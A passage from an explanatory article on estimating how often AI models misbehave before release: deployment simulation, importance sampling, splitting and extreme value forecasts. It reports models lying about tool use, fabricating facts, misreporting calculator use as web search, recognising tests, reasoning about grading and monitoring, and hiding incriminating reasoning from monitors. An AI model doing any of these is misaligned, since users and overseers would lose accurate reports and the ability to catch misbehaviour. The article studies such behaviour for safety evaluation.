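### Forecasting the direction of change

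A developer may first want to know whether a new model will misbehave more or less often than the old one. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation on this question with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which use real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover nine kinds of harmful content, so there were 27 changes to predict across three releases. The production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27. Of those 13, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 and Challenging Prompts for seven.

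The simulation's lead comes entirely from two categories. It was right where the older tests were wrong three times on extremism and twice on violent wrongdoing. In the older extremism tests, no model gave any unsafe answers, so the results were tied, and ties counted as wrong. Extremism was also rare in production, appearing at most twice per 100,000 answers in the first three deployments, or at most about four times in a sample of 200,000. Getting 12 out of 13 right is a good result, but the 13 results aren't independent.

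For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, about what chance would give. Small changes matter less and are also harder to distinguish from noise.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

The simulation also forecasts how often each misbehaviour will occur, which a set of deliberately hard prompts can't do directly. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 15 or 7. The error was much smaller for some GPT-5.4 forecasts and much larger for others.

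| Misbehaviour, cases per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over all 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates, while the old model's rates have a correlation of about 0.87 with them.

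Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of cases that they later observed. In 11 of the 20 categories, the simulation scored better than assuming that nothing would change, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study did not support their main hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption. Common behaviours dominate the average. The simulation gained most on lying about tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and had another large loss on calculator hacking.

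The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which reduces its accuracy most when the real change is small. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change, and a no-change forecast will inevitably do poorly on categories selected because their rates changed.

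The simulation did better against rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, beating them in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). In the blind analysis, it had beaten them in eight (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the team corrected a mistake that had weakened the competing estimates, so they do not treat the final figure as confirmation. The forecasts they filed before the release did not significantly beat either competitor. They also found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and correcting this erased the simulation's apparent lead over the no-change forecast. We know about these mistakes because the team registered its forecasts and published the successive analyses.

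### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the source of these forecast errors, researchers ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversation prefixes, one from its own deployment and one from GPT-5.2's. With prefixes from GPT-5.4's own deployment, the mix of requests matches production, so any difference from the production failure rate must come from the simulated environment or sampling noise. Both runs use the same simulated environment, so comparing them isolates the effect of the older prefixes. The errors from the environment and the older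 prefixes can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was software that ran the model differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. To reduce the smaller error from the prefixes, the team suggests sampling the most recent traffic instead of traffic from the whole previous deployment.

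OpenAI's later practice reflects these findings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), simulating GPT-5.5 on its own traffic reproduced its production rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2. OpenAI now forecasts by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, so that a distortion affecting both equally cancels out. Using this method, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of answers, up from 0.05%, and bad mental health responses in 0.02%, down from 0.03%. No other change was statistically significant. The significance threshold was loose, since up to one in ten unchanged categories would pass it by chance.

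The factor of 1.2 measures how well the simulation reproduces a past deployment, not whether the improved version forecasts the next one better. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can reveal misbehaviour nobody was looking for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found afterwards that an automated search of simulated answers would have discovered it before release. However, this is only one success, identified in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 production conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude from this that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 answers. At that rate we would expect 20 cases, with only a 0.5% chance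 of fewer than ten. But the conclusion assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that appears ten or more times, and calculator hacking is the only example that tests this.

### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations also give the model less evidence than written tests do that it is being tested, so it has less reason to change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as a test or real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for metagaming, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

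| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

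The written tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some real users also triggered the classifier by trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

The simulated conversations in this comparison came from GPT-5.2's own deployment. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier answers in each conversation, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own. The comparison can't measure how often this happens.

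### Simulating the tools

The environment matters most when the model acts as an agent, working through a long task with software tools. One programming task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating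 model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

A simulation that a judge mistakes for real use can still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so it is more useful to compare the simulated and real rates. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were close to those in real use, but the sample included only sessions for which they had the full code. The original session is also a poorer guide if the new model approaches the task very differently.

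OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra, and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same system card describes Astra as less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. To the extent that the flags depend on that reasoning, part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. The same concern applies to the ChatGPT study, where graders read the model's reasoning to judge most forms of dishonesty.

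### A public substitute for private traffic

Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of private ones they can't access. WildChat users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final answers to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. For the dishonest behaviours, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, which outside researchers usually can't see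 either, but this difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a wider comparison, covering five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in production, even though the original conversations predate that behaviour. The errors were much larger for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

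A rough forecast may be good enough for comparing companies, since they cannot replay each other's private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misbehaviour, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The WildChat results might reflect a general tendency that also appears in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect ordinary faults, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right, and they warn that their judge may favour OpenAI's models.

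### What replay cannot forecast

Replayed conversations come from the past, and people's use of a system changes with the seasons, the news and the system itself. Each release in the study was a modest step from the last, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If the new assistant can book flights and the old one couldn't, the old traffic may contain no flight requests to reweight. There is also nothing to reweight for the business accounts, temporary chats and attached files that the study left out.

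The simulation also stops after one answer. In deployment, users reply, and the conversation can take a direction it never took with the old model. In early experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but OpenAI still thinks they could make the method more realistic.

The sample size limits how rare a failure a replay can measure. OpenAI does not expect these experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Larger samples would lower that limit, as would importance sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions. At a billion requests a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million requests would happen about 100 times a day, but a replay of a million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing it.

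## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

A larger replay would eventually catch a failure this rare, but measuring its rate takes many more tests than seeing it once. If a system fails at rate $p$, then $n$ independent tests contain about $np$ failures, give or take $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error, meaning the standard error as a share of the true rate, is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{np} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

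Estimating a failure rate $p$ with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, which takes about $100/p$ tests. For a failure that occurs once in ten million requests, that is a billion tests, as many requests as the chat assistant receives in a day. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for 99.999% success, or "five nines", where measuring the failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes ten million tests. The rule of three needs only $3/p$ failure-free tests because it sets an upper bound on the rate rather than estimating it.

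Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can both reduce this cost. They make failures more common in the tests and then correct the result.

### Importance sampling

In the calendar example, reweighting corrected an accidental mismatch between the tests and deployment. With importance sampling, the tester creates a mismatch on purpose, by drawing inputs from a proposal distribution $Q$ that contains more failures than the real distribution $D$. The correction is the same as before, with $Q$ in place of the test distribution, so the estimate from $n$ tests is

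$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if test $i$ failed and 0 if it passed. If the proposal makes an input 500 times more common than it really is, a failure on that input counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is about household chemicals, and the assistant answers one in 1,000 of these dangerously and never fails on anything else. Its failure rate is one in a million, which would take 100 million randomly sampled requests to measure to within 10%. If the developer makes chemical requests half of the tests, each chemical request has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. One test in 2,000 then fails, so 200,000 tests yield about 100 failures. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/200,000, or one in a million, with the same 10% error from a 500th as many tests. Stratified sampling would work equally well here because there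 are only two groups, but importance sampling can also use a different weight for every input.

The variance of the estimate, in which $e(x)$ is again the elicitation probability of input $x$, shows what makes a good proposal:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{D(x)^2\, e(x)}{Q(x)} - p^2\right)$$

If every input either always fails or never does, the best proposal draws only failing inputs, in proportion to their real frequency. Each drawn input then has a weight of exactly $p$, the failure rate, so a single test is enough to determine it. The tester would need to know every failing input already to build this proposal, so in practice testers try to approximate it.

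### When the proposal misses some failures

The variance becomes very large if $Q$ is tiny on some inputs that cause failures, and the developer may not notice. Suppose the assistant also fails on requests in an unusual dialect, which make up nine in a million of all requests, so that its true failure rate is now one in 100,000. A developer who thinks of chemicals but not the dialect, and so draws only chemical requests, will see about 100 failures in 100,000 tests. The estimate is one in a million, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. The true rate is ten times higher, and further tests would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

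The proposal needs to give the dialect requests more than a little probability. Suppose it includes them a thousand times less often than real traffic does. The estimate is then right on average, but only about one in 1,100 test runs would contain a failure with a weight of 1,000. That run would give an estimate of about one in 100, and the others would still give roughly one in a million. The weights behave like heavy-tailed losses, whose sample mean is usually too low.

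The usual protection is a defensive mixture, in which the developer draws a share $\lambda$ of the tests from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$. If the developer draws 100,000 chemical requests and 100,000 ordinary ones, a dialect failure has a weight of 2, and the chance of seeing at least one is 59%, the same as with the ordinary requests alone. The mixture limits the damage from a bad proposal, but the developer finds unsuspected failures no faster than with plain sampling.

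### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to guess in advance where the failures are. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, in these steps:

1. Choose a score that rises as an outcome gets closer to failure, such as how near a simulated car came to a collision.
2. Draw 1,000 inputs from the original distribution, run the system on each and record the scores.
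3. Set a threshold that the best-scoring 100 inputs reach, and discard the other 900.
4. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again. Make small random changes to the copies, and undo any change that takes a score below the threshold. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the copies representative of all original inputs above the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches actual failure, then multiply together the shares that survived.

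If $s$ is the score, $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ are the thresholds and $L_K$ marks failure, the calculation is

$$p = P(s \geq L_1) \times P(s \geq L_2 \mid s \geq L_1) \times \dots \times P(s \geq L_K \mid s \geq L_{K-1})$$

Six levels, each with a survival rate of one in ten, give a failure rate of one in a million. In the ideal case, the 1,000 inputs at each level are independent, and each estimated survival rate has a relative variance of $(1-0.1)/(0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.009$. The relative variances of independent factors approximately add when the factors are multiplied, so the total is 0.054, and its square root gives a relative error of about 23%. Splitting uses 6,000 inputs to reach this error, while plain sampling would need about 18 million. For a failure rate of one in a billion, splitting would need nine levels and have a relative error of about 28%, which plain sampling would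 need about 12 billion inputs to match.

Real applications need more runs, because copies of the same survivor start out identical and become independent only after many changes. If each copy needs 20 changes, and each change needs a new run of the system, the six-level example takes about 100,000 runs. Plain sampling would still take about 180 times as many.

The main weakness of splitting is that the score can miss some kinds of failure. Suppose it measures how closely the simulated car follows the one in front. The surviving inputs will be those where the car drives too close. If the car also crashes when a sensor misreads an empty road, step 3 will discard most of the inputs that lead to those crashes. The estimate will then be too low, and the error calculation won't reveal the problem. Splitting is also hard to apply to a chat assistant if the grader reports only pass or fail, because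 there are no intermediate scores for choosing which inputs to keep.

Engineers used these methods on simulated vehicles before anyone tried them on language models. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues distinguished estimating a failure rate from proving that failures are impossible and from finding a single failure. They argued that finding one is uninformative for a car in a city, where it is trivial to show that failures exist. Their method includes splitting as a special case, but replaces its hard thresholds with gradual penalties and uses the slope of the safety score to steer sampling towards failures. They assumed that the distribution of traffic situations was known, so they could count only failures that the simulator could produce.

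### Which probability each method estimates

Language models are harder to simulate in this way because text changes in discrete steps and nobody knows the exact distribution of users' requests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls the problem low probability estimation and sets up test cases with known answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests a form of splitting on the same cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method for models that testers can reach only by sending prompts and reading replies.

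Those methods and the one from Kim and colleagues deal with rare inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and Nazeri and colleagues instead keep one prompt fixed and study the model's random answers to it.

| Work | What the probability is over | Check against ground truth | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs made of random tokens | 4.3 billion plain samples | Estimate |
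| Parulekar and Liu | The same random inputs | The same samples | Estimate |
| Kim and colleagues | Maths problems made from templates | A billion draws from stored answers | Estimate with a 99% confidence interval |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Plain sampling in four settings | Estimate |
| *Estimating Tail Risks* | Answers to one fixed prompt | 10,000 plain samples per prompt | Estimate |
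| Nazeri and colleagues | Answers to one fixed prompt | Comparison with plain sampling, which found no harmful answers | Guaranteed lower bound, ordinary upper confidence bound |

None of these results is a failure rate in deployment, because importance sampling over inputs requires the probability $D(x)$ of every input drawn, and nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send a particular paragraph. Researchers instead invent a distribution whose probabilities they can calculate. For future work, Wu and Hilton suggest having a second language model write the inputs. This would produce more natural text with known probabilities, but the result would still depend on how closely that model imitated real users.

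### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton tested three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters, English words or fragments of Python code. As an arbitrary stand-in for failure, they used the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose target tokens that the model would rank first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be of much use.

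Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of importance sampling. The first raises the probability of tokens that increase the target's score, treating each position in the input separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, with steps borrowed from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. The second did better on the larger models, which they attribute to more complex interactions between tokens.

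Their alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability without finding any input that produces the target. It records activations, the numbers a network computes internally, on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. The better of two versions divides each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

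Both kinds of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and all the methods beat plain sampling, though the simpler version of activation extrapolation only barely. Many of the raw estimates were zero, and the scoring rule does not work on zeros, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester in practice would not have those true probabilities, since they are what the tester is trying to find.

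Importance sampling can also fail where another method succeeds. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. A search for an input with a given hash would find nothing, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. But we can still estimate the probability by treating the output as random.

A developer who can estimate the probability of a bad output can train the model to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the bad output and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training, a standard defence. Adversarial training is therefore a special case of minimising a probability estimate. Training to lower an estimate from activation extrapolation could in principle make a failure less likely even if no search can find an input that triggers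 it. However, training might instead make the estimate wrong, for instance by making the two parts of the activations less independent, so the developer would need a separate check that failures had become rarer.

Wu and Hilton also consider a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A tester could build an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input that might occur in deployment, and then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour under that distribution. Their experiments are far from this because they deal with single output tokens. A developer worried about one specific token could filter it out, and the failures that matter usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

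### Choosing an estimator by the cost of its mistakes

The importance sampling methods return zero when they find no input that triggers the target. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's activations, which can change gradually, so they don't have to search through text. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations just before the model's output. Their score is the margin between the target token and the highest-scoring other token, and the model outputs the target when this margin is above zero.

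Whether their method is the best depends on how the scoring rule treats estimates that are too low. Two common rules penalise errors as follows:

| Estimate | Squared error in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss, used by Wu and Hilton |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 1 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 times too low | 4 | 94.4 |
| 100 times too high | 4 | 3.6 |

Under the first rule, the splitting method scored better than the older form of activation extrapolation at all three model sizes. Under the second, the older method scored better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also propose a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. When this rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting scored better on two models and tied on the third. They conclude that someone auditing for catastrophic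 failures may prefer the older method because it errs on the high side, while someone worried about false alarms may prefer splitting.

An estimator that usually overestimates still doesn't provide an upper bound. The methods' errors also varied across target tokens, with a standard deviation between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of between four and more than a thousand. Splitting may also find extreme activations that no real text produces. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification.

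### Runaway answers and wrong sums

RareTrap makes gradual changes possible by generating each prompt from 200 random numbers. A fixed formula converts these numbers into 40 tokens, using a small open model's numerical representation of each token. A slight change in the numbers changes some of the tokens, so splitting works as usual. The distribution is reproducible but artificial, since people don't write to chat assistants in strings of loosely related tokens.

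Eshra and colleagues looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which are expensive to produce, and for answers that repeated themselves endlessly. They used length as the score for the long answers, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated the probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens at 3.4 in 10,000. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one such answer. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so the estimate depends on the filter as well as the model. GPT-5.4 exceeded the 20,000-token limit on about 1.3% of prompts.

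The choice of small model can greatly change the result. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of a runaway answer was 54.5% with prompts based on its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts based on that of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues treat these as different quantities and don't present either as the model's true failure rate. In the four settings where they compared RareTrap with plain sampling, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the plain sample's 95% interval. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

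Kim and colleagues use importance sampling on inputs that look more like real questions. They replaced the names and numbers in school maths problems with variables, giving about 100,000 versions of each. A version counts as a failure when the majority of several sampled answers is wrong. These failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at a low reasoning setting, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

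To find such patterns, Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. They first draw all variables uniformly and note which versions fail. They then shift the probabilities towards the values that appear in the failures, and repeat this ten times. The final proposal is a defensive mixture with 10%, 30% or 50% uniform draws. For most combinations of model and problem, the method reached a given precision with less than half as many tests as plain sampling. The largest reduction in tests was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the next largest was 17-fold. The reductions were small when errors were common or widely spread.

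They checked their 99% confidence intervals by repeating each estimate 100 times and counting how often the interval contained the average of a billion draws from stored answers. They report savings only for settings in which it did so about 99% of the time. A tester without a billion draws could not identify these settings, and so could not be sure that a given interval was reliable.

Despite the method's name, most of the failure rates it measured precisely were well above one in 100,000. On one problem, GPT-OSS-20B was wrong 0.025% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%, a clear difference between two models that would both score about 100% on an ordinary test. But the method can't improve its proposal distribution until it has sampled a failure. Where a million tests produced none, Kim and colleagues could report only the standard upper bound for a run with no failures, about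 5 in a million.

### Rare answers to one prompt

Importance sampling is easier when the prompt is fixed, because the model calculates the probability of every answer. *Estimating Tail Risks* uses a deliberately unsafe version of the model under test as its proposal distribution. The researchers make this version by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of giving that answer, divided by the unsafe version's probability of giving it.

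The weights can easily become extreme because they multiply over the length of an answer. If the unsafe version makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, it makes the whole answer about 17,000 times more likely. One remedy is to have the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and the original model finish the answer, so the later tokens don't change the weight. Another is to blend the two models' probabilities at every token. An automatic search sets the steering strength, the switch point and the blend.

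The researchers first sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these apparent failures may be grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. But if the grader's error rate was the same for every model, Olmo's result implies that the rate was at most about 2 in 100,000, too low to explain most of Llama's failures.

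With 1,000 samples per prompt, the estimates from the unsafe versions generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The method could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Estimates for rarer events are largely unchecked. At a rate of one in 10,000, 10,000 plain samples would contain only one failure on average, and the comparison left out prompts whose plain samples contained no failures. The paper reports elicitation probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, which no experiment of this size could confirm.

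A low probability of failure for one wording of a request is also weak evidence about other wordings. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but the rewrite most likely to get one had a 19% chance. They use extreme value theory and estimates for many prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a larger set is to get a harmful answer.

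A developer with access to the model's internals could apply the method to prompts from real traffic and average the results. If the assistant has the same small chance of failing on every request, the developer could detect that chance on almost any prompt with a few hundred answers from an unsafe version. But if the assistant always fails on a few requests and never on the rest, the developer would miss failures on any prompts that weren't drawn, however well the answers were sampled.

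### Lower bounds and upper bounds

All these estimates could be too low without the tester knowing it. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. They treat all the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token and search it for harmful answers, starting with branches that seem both likely and harmful. Each branch has a known probability, so they can add up the probabilities of the harmful branches they find. Any they miss would only increase the total. The guarantee assumes that the grader is right and that an answer, once harmful, stays harmful whatever comes next.

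One test used a small Llama model and a request for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, a tree search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful answer. Plain sampling with the same budget produced no harmful answers and gave an upper 95% confidence limit of about 5%, roughly 120,000 times the lower bound. The lower bound disproves any claim that the probability is below one in ten million, but it can't show that the model is safe. A guaranteed upper bound from the same tree would require adding up the probabilities of harmless answers until they accounted for nearly all the probability. This is infeasible for answers of any length because each one has a tiny probability.

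Importance sampling can give a statistical upper bound if the weights have a known limit. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describes a method for testing simulated cruise control and drones. The testers first fit a statistical model to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They then draw samples from a defensive mixture that favours the unsafe side, and calculate an upper bound at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. In both case studies, the bound was tighter than the one from plain sampling. DNV states that the bound depends on the simulator resembling the real system and on the assumed operating conditions being right.

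No proposal can lower such a bound indefinitely. Probabilities add up to one, so a proposal that makes some inputs more common must make others rarer. If the tester assumes nothing about where failures lie, they could all be among the rarer inputs, and the tests would then be at least as likely to miss them as plain sampling. This limit applied to the ordinary requests in the stratified sample. A targeted test can still give a tighter bound when plain sampling would find many failures, because it estimates their frequency more precisely. But to show with 95% confidence that the assistant fails less than once in a million requests, the developer needs about three million tests under any proposal, or a separate reason to believe that failures are rare among the inputs the proposal makes rarer.

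## Extrapolating from small tests to large deployments

A developer who can't run millions of tests can still measure how close each test came to failure and use the tests that came closest to forecast the worst cases in a large deployment. Hydrologists similarly use 50 years of river levels to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years.

### Extending the tail of a sample

The mathematics behind this is extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is similar to the central limit theorem, but concerns the maximum instead of the average. If the largest of $n$ independent draws from one distribution is suitably shifted and rescaled as $n$ grows, and its distribution settles into a fixed shape, that shape is one of three.

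| Limiting form | Tail that leads to it | How the typical maximum changes when the sample is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Lighter than any power law, such as exponential or normal | For an exponential tail, it rises by a fixed amount |
| Fréchet | A power law, such as the Pareto distribution | It grows by a fixed factor (6.8 for a tail exponent of 1.2) |
| Weibull | A hard upper limit | It closes a fixed share of the gap to the limit (90% for a uniform distribution) |

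Someone who knows which form applies can therefore extend the observed tail beyond the sample. The draws must be independent, and future draws must come from the same distribution. The tail must also be regular, which rules out some distributions of whole numbers, such as the Poisson, because the distribution of the maximum never settles into a fixed shape. The sample must also be large enough that its highest values already follow the limiting form, and the theorem doesn't provide a minimum size.

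### A forecast from ten scores

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, apply this idea to elicitation probabilities. They convert each request's elicitation probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. Unlike a probability, the score has no upper limit. If its maximum tends to the Gumbel form, the share $S$ of requests that score above $\psi$ should roughly follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, far enough into the tail:

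$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one request in $n$ exceeds, which they then convert back into a probability:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

Suppose the developer of the chat assistant measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 requests. The ten highest, in failures per million answers, are 1,000, 400, 150, 120, 80, 45, 40, 30, 20 and 18. The fit treats the highest as a 1-in-1,001 case, the second as a 2-in-1,001 case, and so on. It gives $a = -4.95$ and $b = -16.4$, which the developer can use to make three forecasts.

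| Forecast | What it measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among $n$ requests | 1.3% for 10,000 requests, 18% for a million, 66% for a billion |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of requests with elicitation probabilities above a threshold | One in 85 million above 50%, or about 12 a day |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if each request gets one answer | 52% for 100,000 requests |

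To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment. They use the measured probabilities for ordinary requests and the line for requests rarer than any in the evaluation set. The 52% figure is based on the assumption that the other 990 requests contribute nothing. Averaging the measured probabilities would give a lower figure, 17%, because 1,000 requests probably don't include the riskiest ones.

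They expect the Gumbel form in particular because of an analogy with training. A model's prediction error falls along a power law as its developers put more effort into training, and drawing more requests in search of the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but only experiments can show how well it works.

### How accurate the forecasts were

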